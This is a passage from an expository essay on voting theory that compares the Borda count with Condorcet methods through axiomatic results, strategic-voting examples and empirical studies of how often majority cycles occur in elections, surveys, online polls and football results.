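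But the tactic works only if voters reliably rank the extra candidates below B. If A's supporters and B's supporters each split evenly over whether B or C is better, B and C get 90 points each and A wins with 120, and adding more candidates of this kind never helps. A's party can also respond. If it nominates D, whom everyone ranks directly below A, the ballots become ADBC and BCAD, and A beats B by 220 points to 180. The result then depends on how many candidates each party puts up, which is not a good way to choose between A and B.

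Saari and other defenders of Borda answer that including C gives us information about A and B. Forty voters rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. The 60 voters who prefer A to B place them next to each other, but the 40 who prefer B put another candidate in between. If we count one vote for each place by which a voter ranks one above the other, B leads by 80 to 60. Risse quotes Michael Dummett, who regards the number of options between two candidates as a rough measure of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. On that view, new options should be able to change the result, and calling this a fatal defect assumes that majorities ought to decide. Risse considers the answer legitimate, and notes that Dummett still proposed ways to deal with the manipulation.

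Whether the extra place carries information depends on who C is. Suppose each voter's favourite is worth 1 to them, their last choice is worth 0, and B is worth u to the 60 voters who rank her second. A's total is then 60 and B's is 40 + 60u, which is higher if u is above ⅓. The Borda count in effect sets u at ½. If B is a moderate whom A's supporters like almost as much as A, u is close to 1 and B is the better choice. If C is a copy of B, A's supporters dislike the two about equally, so u is close to 0 and A is better. The ballots are identical in both cases. Dummett's defence is weakest in the second case, which is the one the critics describe.

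### Foley and Maskin's case for Condorcet voting

In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025) recommend Condorcet voting for American elections. They argue that it respects the will of the majority, favours compromise and prevents a third candidate from deciding a contest between two others. In their main example, 45% of voters rank the candidates Red, Purple, Blue; 25% rank them Purple, Red, Blue; and 30% rank them Blue, Purple, Red. Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. But Red wins under plurality voting and under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates Purple first.

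The Borda count elects Purple too, so the example is evidence only against the other methods. The same is true of Foley and Maskin's guess at how Ohio would have voted in 2022 if Rob Portman, a traditional Republican, had run for the Senate as an independent against the Democrat Tim Ryan and the Republican JD Vance. Portman is the first choice of only 16% of voters but beats both rivals head to head, and he also has the highest Borda score. Foley and Maskin acknowledge that Borda promotes compromise and has two advantages over Condorcet voting: it always has a winner, and it takes some account of how strongly voters feel.

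Foley and Maskin's argument about third candidates does bear on the dispute with Saari. Suppose Blue's supporters moved Blue to last place and kept Purple above Red. Purple would then be the first choice of 55% and should clearly win. Since nobody has changed their mind about Purple and Red, Foley and Maskin conclude that Red shouldn't win the original election either. The same reasoning applies to the 60 ABC and 40 BCA voters. If the 40 move C to last place, their ranking becomes BAC, and A wins the Borda count by 160 to 140. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so by this argument B shouldn't beat A in the original election. A supporter of Borda has to reply that moving C is relevant because it brings A and B closer together on those 40 ballots.

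The appeal to compromise gives Condorcet voting less support in this example. When voters and candidates lie along a left–right line, the Condorcet winner is the middle voter's favourite. If the candidates stand in the order A, B, C, both groups' rankings fit the line, and the middle voter is one of the 60 who put A first. Yet B stands between the other two and is everyone's first or second choice. A is the compromise in Foley and Maskin's sense, but many people would use the word for B.

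Their main objection to the Borda count is strategic voting. Their example is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat. The Republican Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner, but instant-runoff voting elected the Democrat Mary Peltola. Begich would also have won the Borda count. But suppose 12% of the electorate, all of whom ranked Peltola first, Begich second and the Republican Sarah Palin third, had moved Palin above Begich. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, Begich's score per 100 voters would have fallen from 211.5 to 199.5, and Peltola would have won with 200.5.

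Condorcet voting can also be vulnerable to this. The same false ballots create a cycle in which Palin beats Begich by 4 percentage points, Begich beats Peltola by 3 and Peltola beats Palin by 4. Kemeny's method and Ranked Pairs would discard Begich's win, the weakest of the three, and elect Peltola. The protection comes from Foley and Maskin's rule for breaking cycles, which counts the different rankings that put each candidate first, ignoring any that fewer than 5% of voters submit, and eliminates the candidate with the lowest count. A centrist's supporters tend to disagree about second place, so centrists usually do well. In the Alaskan example, Palin has the lowest count and is eliminated, and Begich then beats Peltola by 46 to 43. The rule resists manipulation only if voters' rankings come close to fitting a left–right line, and Foley and Maskin leave open how serious a threat strategic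 voting is in practice.

In the 60–40 election, a Condorcet-consistent method needs no such rule. The 40 voters' true ranking might be BAC, and they might be putting C above A only to help B. This makes B win under the Borda count, unless A's supporters retaliate by moving C above B. A still wins under any Condorcet-consistent method, because 60 of the 100 voters rank A first.

Foley and Maskin also propose a ballot on which voters choose between each pair of candidates directly instead of ranking them, so that everyone can follow the count. A voter could then choose A over B, B over C and C over A on a single ballot. This would bring back the cyclic voters whom Risse excluded by asking for rankings. Their presence is the only case in which he concedes that Saari's warning about pairwise votes has force.

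## What the axioms say about cancelling cycles

The Borda count is the only method that satisfies a certain short list of conditions, or axioms, and Kemeny's method is the only one that satisfies another. The two lists have a lot in common, so their few differences show what makes cycles cancel and what a supporter of the Condorcet winner has to give up.

### Young's axioms for the Borda count

The first list is from Young's *An axiomatization of Borda's rule* (1974), which deals with choosing winners. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* restates the axioms for methods that rank all the candidates:

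- Neutrality: renaming the candidates changes the result only by the same renaming.
- Consistency: if two separate electorates both rank X at least as high as Y, so does the combined electorate. If either of them ranks X strictly higher, so does the combined electorate.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the result is her ranking.
- Cancellation: if every pairwise contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

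Only the Borda count satisfies all four axioms, none of which is stated in terms of points or cycles. But consistency implies that a group of voters whose own result is a complete tie can't change the result of a group it joins, and Saari needs this principle to cancel triples in a larger electorate.

The axioms also apply to elections without any triples, such as the one in which 60 voters rank the candidates ABC and 40 rank them BCA. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but the axioms put B first:

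1. Add 40 voters with the ranking CAB and 40 with BAC. These rankings are opposites, so the new voters tie every contest. By cancellation and consistency, they don't affect the result.
2. The electorate now contains 40 triples of ABC, BCA and CAB. The candidates tie in each triple, so by consistency we can remove all 40.
3. This leaves 20 ABC voters and 40 BAC voters. The ABC voters and 20 of the BAC voters tie A with B. The other 20 put B first, so B finishes above A.

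Saari's explanation in terms of cancelling ballots therefore covers this election too, provided that we can add opposite ballots as well as remove them.

A similar argument works for any number of candidates. First, the result can depend only on the margins. Suppose two electorates have the same margins, and form a third by reversing every ballot in the first. Pooling the third with either of the others ties every contest. Pooling all three therefore adds a tied group (the second and third) to the first electorate, and also adds a tied group (the first and third) to the second, so both must have the same result as the pool.

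Next, suppose the margins consist of a single cycle, A→B→C→A, and every other contest is tied. A, B and C must tie, by the same renaming argument as for a Condorcet triple. A fourth candidate, D, can't finish above them. If D did, swapping the names of A and B would reverse the cycle and leave D on top. Pooling the original and swapped electorates would then put D on top even though every contest is tied, which violates cancellation. D can't finish below the others for the same reason.

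Every cyclic part is a sum of three-cycles, so purely cyclic margins always produce a complete tie. By consistency, adding them to other margins doesn't change the result. (Copying every voter enough times avoids fractional votes and doesn't change the result either.) This leaves the ranking part, which depends only on each candidate's sum of margins. Faithfulness ensures that the candidate with the largest sum comes first rather than last.

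Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, proved a version that also allows voters with cyclic preferences. It replaces faithfulness with monotonicity, which roughly means that gaining support can't hurt a candidate. A voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A contributes a pure cycle, so her vote has no effect. These axioms cancel cycles whether or not the voters have consistent rankings, so they don't support Saari's view that the natural result is a tie for a Condorcet triple but a cycle when some voters are cyclic.

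### The same idea applied to whole rankings

*A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) applies consistency to whole rankings. The methods it considers return one or more best rankings, with more than one if there is a tie. Consistency requires that if two electorates have any best rankings in common, the combined electorate chooses exactly those.

Under Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition, a method cannot choose a ranking with Y directly above X if a majority prefers X to Y. If X and Y tie and are neighbours in a chosen ranking, the method must also choose the ranking with the two swapped. Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's method, which chooses the rankings that go against the fewest pairwise votes, is the only neutral and consistent method that meets this condition.

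They prove this from a weaker condition called quasi-Condorcet, under which a candidate who ties every pairwise contest can be placed anywhere in the ranking. Only three neutral and consistent methods satisfy it. One is Kemeny's, another reverses Kemeny's rankings, and the third always declares every ranking equally good. Of the three, only Kemeny's is faithful.

In this setting a Condorcet triple isn't a complete tie. In the earlier election with the four ballots ABC, BCA, CAB and BAC, A ties with both rivals and B beats C, so the best rankings should be those with B above C and A anywhere: ABC, BAC and BCA. If the triple on its own made all six rankings equally good, then by consistency the fourth ballot would decide the result, and BAC would be the only best ranking.

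By symmetry, the triple's best rankings must be all six, only ABC, BCA and CAB, or only their reverses. The reverses include BAC, so they lead to the same contradiction, and the best rankings must therefore be ABC, BCA and CAB. Risse likewise treated a triple as evidence for these rankings over their reverses.

The Borda count ranks the four voters' candidates BAC because A scores higher than C, who lost to B, and lower than B, who beat C. Kemeny's method leaves A's position open because as many voters prefer A to C as prefer C to A. The Borda count makes sense for someone who wants to measure each candidate's standing, and Kemeny's method makes sense for someone who wants to know which pairwise claims the voters support.

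The form of the result can matter more than the axioms. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* (Brandl and Peters, 2018) studies methods that sort the candidates into an approved group and a disapproved group. Only one of these methods satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and the quasi-Condorcet condition. It approves candidates with above-average Borda scores and disapproves those with below-average scores, while candidates exactly at the average can go in either group. For full rankings, the same four conditions lead to Kemeny's method. So cycles cancel when the result is two groups but not when it is a full ranking. This fits Zwicker's finding that a cycle contributes nothing when we split the candidates into a top and a bottom group.

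### Why a Condorcet method can't be consistent about winners

Most elections need a winner rather than a ranking. For winners, consistency means that if two electorates share any winners, the combined electorate elects exactly the shared winners. No method that always elects the Condorcet winner satisfies this condition.

If two voters rank the candidates BAC and one ranks them ABC, B beats A by 2 to 1 and C by 3 to 0, so B is the Condorcet winner. Adding two Condorcet triples brings in six more voters, two each for ABC, BCA and CAB. If those six voters produce a complete tie, consistency requires B to win the combined election. But the nine voters together are three ABC, two BAC, two BCA and two CAB, so A beats each rival by 5 to 4 and is the Condorcet winner.

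Breaking the tie among the six voters doesn't help. If the method chooses B, B wins in both groups but loses when they are combined. If it chooses A or C, we can relabel the first three ballots to create the same conflict for that candidate. For A, we can use two ACB voters and one CAB voter. A is the Condorcet winner among these three, but C beats both rivals in the combined electorate. Young and Levenglick prove the general result with a similar argument, which they credit to Bengt Hansson.

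The conflict can also arise between two districts with clear winners. Suppose the first has four ABC voters, five BCA and four CAB. A beats B by 3 votes, while B beats C and C beats A by 5 each. Kemeny's method drops the weakest win and ranks the candidates BCA. The second district has four BAC voters and three ABC, so the method ranks them BAC. B wins both districts, but over all 20 voters A beats each rival 11 to 9 and wins under every Condorcet-consistent method.

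Kemeny's method is still consistent in Young and Levenglick's sense, because the two districts agreed on the winner but not on the ranking. Its defenders can also explain the reversal by pointing out that the method set aside the first district's majority for A over B only because it was part of a cycle. The combined electorate has no cycle, so the majorities for A count again. That explanation is coherent, but many voters would still find it strange that a candidate can win every district and lose the election.

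A method that keeps consistency for winners and treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must be a positional method, perhaps with further positional methods to break ties. This rules out every Condorcet-consistent method but still allows plurality voting, which fails the cancellation axiom.

### Maskin's weaker form of independence

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) derives the Borda count from a much weaker consistency axiom. He starts from Arrow's condition that the group's order of A and B may depend only on how voters order the two, and relaxes it so that the group's order may also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them.

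Like Dummett, Maskin takes the candidates a voter ranks between two others as a sign of how strongly she prefers one of the two to the other. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a voter, but we know only her ranking. If she ranks them ACB, the gap between A and B is 10. If she ranks them ABC the gap is 4, and if CAB it is 6. Maskin proves that the expected gap is always larger when C is in between, as long as we have no prior reason to treat the candidates differently. This assumption fails if we know that C is a copy of B, put up by B's party. The proof also doesn't show that the larger gap should count twice as much, as it does under the Borda count.

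The factor of two comes from the Condorcet triple. Suppose every voter ranks the candidates ABC, BCA or CAB, as in the 70-voter election. ABC and CAB put A directly above B, while BCA puts B two places above A, so under Maskin's condition the order of A and B can depend only on how many voters have the ranking BCA. If a third of the voters have each ranking, the candidates tie by symmetry. A and B must therefore tie whenever a third have BCA, however the others divide between ABC and CAB. Maskin also assumes that extra support breaks a tie, so A finishes above B when fewer than a third have BCA and below B when more do.

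In the 70-voter election, a third of the voters is 23⅓. The 23 BCA voters are fewer than a third, so A finishes above B. The 22 CAB voters are also fewer than a third, so B finishes above C. The 25 ABC voters are more than a third, so A finishes above C. The ranking is ABC, as in the Borda count.

Majority rule sets the threshold at half instead of a third. All three groups are smaller than half the electorate, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But three groups that make up the whole electorate can't all be smaller than a third of it, or all larger, so a threshold of a third never produces a cycle.

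Arrow's independence condition and Maskin's are equivalent for these ballots, because every voter who prefers A to B ranks the same number of candidates between the two. The Borda count satisfies Maskin's condition, so here it also satisfies Arrow's.

For unrestricted ballots, Maskin needs a consistency axiom that applies only when several groups produce the same ranking without ties. The top candidate in that ranking must then win when the groups combine. Kemeny's method, Copeland's method and many others satisfy this axiom, so it is Maskin's independence condition that excludes them.

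Kemeny's method violates this axiom in the election with 14 ABC voters, 13 BCA and 7 CAB, where it gives the ranking ABC. Suppose three ABC voters move C from last place to first, leaving A directly above B. The margins are now 8 for A over B, 14 for B over C and 12 for C over A. A's win over B is now the weakest, so Kemeny's method drops it and ranks the candidates BCA. B is now above A, although nobody has changed how they rank A and B or how many candidates they place between them. The Borda count puts B above A by five points in both cases.

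A defender of Kemeny's method can reply that C's new votes matter because they change which majority is easiest to give up. This reply applies only when there is a cycle, because otherwise the method follows the majorities.

Maskin's condition also limits his and Foley's argument for Condorcet voting. In their example with Red, Purple and Blue, Blue's supporters move Blue from first place to last. Blue is never between Purple and Red on those ballots, so Maskin's condition still implies that the order of Purple and Red shouldn't change. But in the election with 60 ABC and 40 BCA voters, moving C to last place on the 40 ballots removes C from between B and A, so Maskin's condition allows the order of A and B to change. Maskin notes that even someone who thinks strength of preference shouldn't count in political elections may want to consider it in welfare economics, where the options are policies.

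### When groups of voters can differ in influence

Maskin assumes that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (Gendler, 2024) weakens this assumption so that no individual voter can have a special role, but some groups can have more influence than others of the same size. This happens in elections with equal-sized constituencies, where a group has more influence if its members live in the same constituency.

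Gendler considers elections in which every ballot belongs to one Condorcet triple. If the number of voters is divisible by three, Maskin's independence condition and neutrality still allow only the Borda count, its reverse, and a method that always declares a tie. If the number is at least 11 and not divisible by three, they also allow other methods.

The 70-voter election is close enough to show how Gendler's method works. A leads B by one Borda point because 23 voters, just under a third, rank the candidates BCA. The method follows the Borda count except when a group of exactly 23 voters appears on a list. If the group of BCA voters is on the list, B finishes above A and the ranking becomes BAC. Any two groups on the list share a member, but groups of voters with different rankings don't, so at most one contest can be reversed this way, which prevents a cycle.

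In Gendler's examples, the result differs from the Borda count only when the two candidates are at most one Borda point apart. Gendler shows that when the scores aren't as close as possible to a tie, any method meeting the conditions must agree with the Borda count at least 96% of the time, and conjectures that it must always agree in those cases. Treating groups unequally therefore leaves little room for methods that differ from the Borda count. The result doesn't help a critic who rejects Maskin's independence condition, because it covers only methods that satisfy that condition.

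### Removing losers one round at a time

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* examines what happens to Young's axioms when a method repeatedly removes losing candidates. In each round, the method calculates the remaining candidates' Borda scores and removes one or more of the candidates with the lowest scores. Baldwin's method removes only the candidate with the lowest score, or all those tied for it. Nanson's method removes everyone at or below the average score, and a strict version removes only those below it.

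All three methods elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because her score is above average in every round. More generally, a method of this kind is Condorcet-consistent exactly when it never removes a candidate with an above-average score. Any such candidate could be the Condorcet winner in another election with the same sums of margins but a different cyclic part. Since the method removes candidates based only on the sums, it would remove her in that election too.

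The axioms keep neutrality and cancellation but weaken the other two:

- Weak faithfulness requires only that a single voter's favourite survive the first round.
- Bottom consistency applies only to the group of candidates in last place. Candidates whom two electorates both place in that group must stay there when the electorates combine, and if the two groups are identical, the combined group must be too. An electorate that is completely tied can't affect who is in last place.
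- Bottom independence requires that removing the last-placed group leave the others in the order they would have had if only they had run.

These axioms imply that the cyclic part can't affect which candidate is eliminated in the current round. The proof is the one above for pure cycles, applied only to last place. But if a cycle loses a member, the rest of it can affect the next round.

An example from the paper has three ABC voters, two BCA and one CAB. The candidates' pairwise margins sum to 2 for A, 2 for B and −4 for C, so C is eliminated first. A then beats B by 4 to 2, giving the ranking ABC. If four voters are added for each of the rankings BAC, CBA and ACB, C is still eliminated first. But eight of these 12 voters prefer B to A, so B now beats A by 10 to 8 and the ranking is BAC. The added voters tie all three candidates on their own, yet they change the winner, which violates Young's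 consistency axiom. Under the ordinary Borda count, A and B tie for first place with or without the added voters.

These methods don't always follow the majorities further down the ranking. In the earlier four-candidate election with 21 voters, the majority ranking is CBDA and the Borda ranking is BCAD. Baldwin's method removes D and then A, and C beats B in the last round. The result, CBAD, follows the majority ranking at the top but puts A above D, even though D beats A by 5 votes. Nanson's method removes A and D together, so they tie for last place.

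The paper derives from its axioms that the Condorcet winner should win, rather than assuming it. Bottom independence most clearly separates these axioms from the ordinary Borda count, which violates it in the 21-voter election when D's withdrawal puts C above B.

### Which axioms each side has to reject

Supporters of the Borda count have to reject both bottom independence and the principle that a Condorcet winner should always win. They can argue against both that a candidate's results against weak rivals are evidence about how voters see her, even when those rivals lose.

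Supporters of Kemeny's method have to reject consistency for winners and Maskin's independence condition. They can argue that a vote should choose among whole rankings, so two groups of voters who agree only on first place need not produce the same winner when combined. This argument suits a committee that needs a full order of priority better than an election for a single office, where nobody uses the rest of the ranking.

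Ranked Pairs also violates consistency for winners. With three candidates it agrees with Kemeny's method when the margins all differ, but Maskin notes that with four or more it fails even his weak consistency axiom. Several groups of voters can each produce the same strict ranking under Ranked Pairs, yet elect someone other than its top candidate when they combine. Supporters of the method have to argue that respecting the largest majorities matters more than avoiding this inconsistency.

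## How often cycles occur and how large the cyclic part is

The cyclic part of the margins can change the winner even when there is no majority cycle, so its size matters as well as how often cycles occur. Majority cycles are rare in public elections. There is less evidence on the size of the cyclic part when no cycle appears, because most studies report only whether there was a Condorcet winner.

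### Elections with ranked ballots

Todd and Volić tested BallotRank, their random-walk method, on four collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
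| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The US collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The polls come from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Their averages include only the polls that had a Condorcet winner.

The last column doesn't exactly count cycles, because a tied contest can leave an election without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle, and an election can have a Condorcet winner even if there is a cycle among the other candidates.

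Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections (1.1%). They left out elections in which a majority ranked the same candidate first, which raises the percentage because such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner.

These two studies aren't independent evidence. Of the 1,171 elections, 1,066 are Scottish, mostly from the same 2012, 2017 and 2022 council elections that Todd and Volić used. Both studies also took US ballots from the same public archive. *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) uses a newer collection of 401 US, 1,128 Scottish and 325 Australian elections, which overlaps heavily with the others. Adding the three totals would count many elections two or three times.

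Of the 16 public elections without a Condorcet winner, 14 were Scottish. Most of the Scottish elections filled three or four seats, so voters usually weren't choosing a single winner, and parties often ran several candidates.

Many voters also leave candidates unranked. McCune and Wilson report that in a typical US election with three candidates, about 35% of voters rank only one. Researchers usually treat the unranked candidates as tied for last place, so these ballots have only two levels, and a ballot with two levels has no cyclic part. We therefore can't tell how often cycles would appear if everyone ranked all the candidates.

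### Surveys in 59 countries

Most countries don't use ranked ballots, but surveys can show how voters might have filled them in. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys from 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021. On average, about 1,730 people per election rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties.

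The study found a Condorcet winner in every parliamentary election and in all but one of the presidential elections. The exception, Peru in 2011, had a cycle that disappeared when the sample was weighted to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. The study also covered cycles below the Condorcet winner. Of the 8,099 groups of three candidates or parties, five (0.06%) formed a cycle.

Some of the contests were very close. Among 938 respondents in the Netherlands in 2017, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GreenLeft. Despite the narrow margins, a slightly different sample may not have easily produced a cycle. One way to get a cycle would be for GreenLeft to overtake the VVD and the VVD to overtake D66. The only strict ranking that helps with both changes is GreenLeft, VVD, D66, and only 50 respondents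 had it. Someone who ranks the VVD first, D66 second and GreenLeft last, for example, helps the VVD overtake D66 but makes it harder for GreenLeft to overtake the VVD.

Barbaro and Kurella tested this by resampling each survey 10,000 times. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample produced a cycle.

Their explanation is that voters judge parties largely by ideology, so few people rank the party in the middle last. In the Dutch example, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 below both of the others. This comes close to Sen's condition, under which three candidates can't form a cycle if there is one whom no voter ranks last. Politics doesn't have to be one-dimensional for this to work. Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe voters' ratings in 83% of the elections.

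The surveys cover a much wider range of countries than the ranked ballots do, but they measure stated ratings rather than votes. They also omit some US presidential elections, because respondents rated only two candidates in them. In their review of earlier research, Barbaro and Kurella identify two national elections that probably had a cycle, one in Denmark in 1994 and one in the United States in 2016.

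### What probability models predict

Cycles are much more common in the simplest probability model, impartial culture, in which each voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, give a formula for the probability that a particular candidate is the Condorcet winner. For large electorates, the formula implies that 9% of elections with three candidates have no Condorcet winner, rising to 25% with five, 37% with seven and 45% with nine. Scottish council elections have seven candidates on average, and only 1.3% of them lack a Condorcet winner.

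Impartial culture fails because it assumes no candidate is more popular than any other. Every margin is zero on average, so random variation decides every contest. With 10,000 voters, a typical margin is about 100 votes. If each voter instead had a 55% chance of preferring A to B, the expected margin would be 1,000 votes, ten times the typical random variation. McCune and Wilson call impartial culture a "worst-case" environment because it makes elections so close.

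Caizergues and colleagues also study the Mallows model, which assumes that voters' rankings cluster around one central ranking. A ranking becomes less likely by the same factor for each swap of neighbouring candidates that separates it from the central one. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the top candidate in the central ranking is the Condorcet winner approaches 1. They show that with three candidates, the probability of any other outcome shrinks exponentially.

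The cyclic part doesn't disappear when cycles are rare. Suppose the central ranking is ABC and each swap halves the probability. We would then expect eight of every 21 voters to rank the candidates ABC, four ACB, four BAC, two BCA, two CAB and one CBA. A beats B by 7, B beats C by 7 and A beats C by 11, so the cyclic part is (7 + 7 − 11)/3 = 1 vote in each contest. With 21,000 voters we would expect it to be 1,000 votes, even though a cycle would be almost impossible.

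A large electorate makes the outcome more likely to match the underlying pattern of preferences, so it doesn't prevent cycles in general. If voters chose ABC, BCA and CAB with probabilities in the ratio 25:23:22, as in the 70-voter election, a cycle would become almost certain as their number grew. These results assume that voters choose independently. They depend even more on which rankings are assumed to be likely, and only data on voters can establish that.

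### Why online polls have fewer Condorcet winners

Online polls typically have more options and far fewer voters than public elections. More options create more opportunities for a cycle, and with fewer voters, chance has more influence on the results. The options also needn't lie on a shared political scale. People choosing a restaurant, for example, may prioritize price, distance and food differently.

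Ties can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so some of the 26.4% of polls without one may have ties rather than cycles. If 32 people each choose between two options at random, they tie 14% of the time, while 5,000 people tie only about 1% of the time. Caizergues and colleagues found that under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner is less likely when the number of voters is even. With three candidates and 100 voters, correcting for ties lowers the probability from 91% to about 79%. No such correction is needed with 101 voters.

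Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) find an even larger effect of the number of options in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They consider a few people who rank many responses from a language model so that developers can train it to give answers people prefer. In their model, each person builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next response at random, with better responses more likely to come first. With at least three people, the probability of a cycle among some of the responses approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

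If all responses are equally good, the majority votes of three people form a cycle on any particular three responses with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%.

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't reproduce majority preferences that contain a cycle. But the cycle may involve only responses that nobody would choose. The result also requires enough randomness in people's rankings, and we can infer little from it about elections, which have few candidates and many voters.

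### How large the cyclic part is

A single complete ballot provides a benchmark. If a voter ranks n candidates, all n(n−1)/2 margins have size 1, and the candidates' sums of margins run from n−1 down to −(n−1) in steps of 2. The squared length of the ranking part is therefore (n² − 1)/3, and the cyclic part accounts for a share of

(n − 2) / (3n).

In the tally from a single ballot, the cyclic part accounts for one ninth of the squared length with three candidates, one fifth with five, and always less than a third. The share is the same for a unanimous electorate and, under impartial culture, for the expected squared length. With ten candidates, the cyclic part has 36 of the 45 dimensions but only 27% of the squared length, so the number of dimensions greatly overstates its size.

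The 2021 election for Minneapolis's Ward 2 city council seat is one of the two US elections without a Condorcet winner. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Each of the three beat both other candidates, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, by more than 2,000 votes, and Anderson beat Gaskin by 2,740. We can split the results using the margins that Todd and Volić published, first with all five candidates and then with only the three in the cycle.

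| Contest | Margin | Ranking part (five) | Cyclic part (five) | Ranking part (three) | Cyclic part (three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab over Gordon | 225 | 379.2 | −154.2 | 120.7 | 104.3 |
| Gordon over Worlobah | 73 | 78.0 | −5.0 | −31.3 | 104.3 |
| Worlobah over Arab | 15 | −457.2 | 472.2 | −89.3 | 104.3 |

The cyclic part accounts for only 0.9% of the squared length with all five candidates, far less than in a unanimous election, but 58% with only the three leading candidates. The five-candidate figure is small because the large wins over Anderson and Gaskin make up nearly all of the squared length. The result depends on how the cyclic part compares with the gaps between the leading candidates. Between Worlobah and Arab, it is just large enough to outweigh Arab's lead.

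Both calculations put Arab first, but Gordon is second with five candidates and third with three. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, the cycle would not have occurred and Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson give Worlobah's margin over Arab as 19 rather than 15, presumably because they processed some ballots differently.

The treatment of incomplete ballots also affects the Borda ranking. McCune and Wilson calculated Borda scores for the last three candidates in three ways. Worlobah comes last if unranked candidates get no points, Gordon if they get the average of the points for the unfilled places, and Arab if each gets the points for second place. Only averaging gives the same order as the ranking part of the margins. Removing the cyclic part by counting Borda points therefore requires dividing the points for unfilled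 places equally among the unranked candidates.

The cyclic part was much larger in the other US election without a Condorcet winner, the 2022 school board race in Oakland. The margins of 299, 557 and 46 have a cyclic part of 300⅔ votes in each contest, which accounts for 67.5% of their squared length. In the ranking part, Resnick leads Hutchinson by only 1⅔ votes, so the result would still be very close without the cyclic part.

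Barbaro and Kurella provide an indirect measure of the cyclic part in elections without a cycle. They found that 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners, so the two methods disagreed in about 17 of the 253 elections. If parties with tied ratings shared their points equally, the cyclic part caused these disagreements, nearly all of which occurred in elections without a cycle at the top. The choice between Borda and Condorcet therefore matters more often than the rarity of cycles suggests, though still in only about one election in 15.

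### Testing for cycles in football results

Singh and Davidov test whether the cyclic part of a set of comparisons is larger than chance would produce. They start by assuming that each competitor has a fixed strength and that expected results depend only on differences in strength. Even under this assumption, random variation will produce some cyclic part. They square the cyclic part for each pair, multiply the square by the number of times the pair met, and add up the results. They reject the assumption if the total is larger than random variation could plausibly produce.

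They applied the test to the 2022–23 English Premier League season, in which 20 teams played each other twice. They measured each result by the difference in expected goals, an estimate of how many goals each team's chances were worth. With 20 teams, the cyclic part has 171 dimensions, so random variation alone should produce a total of about 171 times the variance of a single match. Chance would produce a total as large as the actual one less than once in 1,000 seasons.

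To find the cycles responsible, Singh and Davidov first looked for pairs with a statistically significant cyclic part, then selected three-cycles containing those pairs. They ended up with three:

- Aston Villa over Brighton, Brighton over West Ham, West Ham over Aston Villa
- Chelsea over Liverpool, Liverpool over Manchester United, Manchester United over Chelsea
- Leeds over Leicester, Leicester over Manchester City, Manchester City over Leeds.

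The first two are cycles in the fitted results. The third is not, because Manchester City are strong enough that the model still predicts they will beat Leicester. The cyclic part does make Leeds the predicted winner against Leicester, although Leicester have the higher estimated strength.

The evidence that fixed strengths don't explain everything is stronger than the evidence for these particular cycles. In Singh and Davidov's simulations, their method identified the right cycles reliably only when each pair met many times, and these teams met twice. A standard alternative, the LASSO, selected no cycles. Singh and Davidov also acknowledge that changes in strength over time can make results look inconsistent. For example, a team that improves in the spring could make the results look inconsistent even if there is no lasting cycle.

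A gambler who knew about the cycles could make an estimated total expected profit of 19.5 units by betting one unit on each affected pair. This estimate assumes that the fitted model is exactly right, and more than half of the profit comes from the match between Leicester and Manchester City. We would need results from another season to know whether the cycles help with prediction.

### Whether the cyclic part is noise

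Singh and Davidov conclude that cyclicality is a structural part of the data and "not merely a lack of fit". In one of their simulations, 20 competitors met 30 times each and the true results contained two three-cycles. Keeping the entire observed cyclic part gave the wrong winner in about 8 of the 190 pairs, and removing all of it gave the wrong winner in about 4. Keeping only the cycles that their method detected reduced this to fewer than one. So when each result contains random error, much of the cyclic part can be noise even if some of it is real.

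An election's margins count everyone who voted, but we can still ask whether the cyclic part looks random. With three candidates and complete ballots, if each voter were equally likely to have a ranking from either Condorcet triple, the spin would typically be about the square root of the number of voters. Condorcet's 81 voters have a spin of 19, which is moderately unusual given a typical value of 9. The 70-voter election has a spin of 70, against a typical value of 8.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

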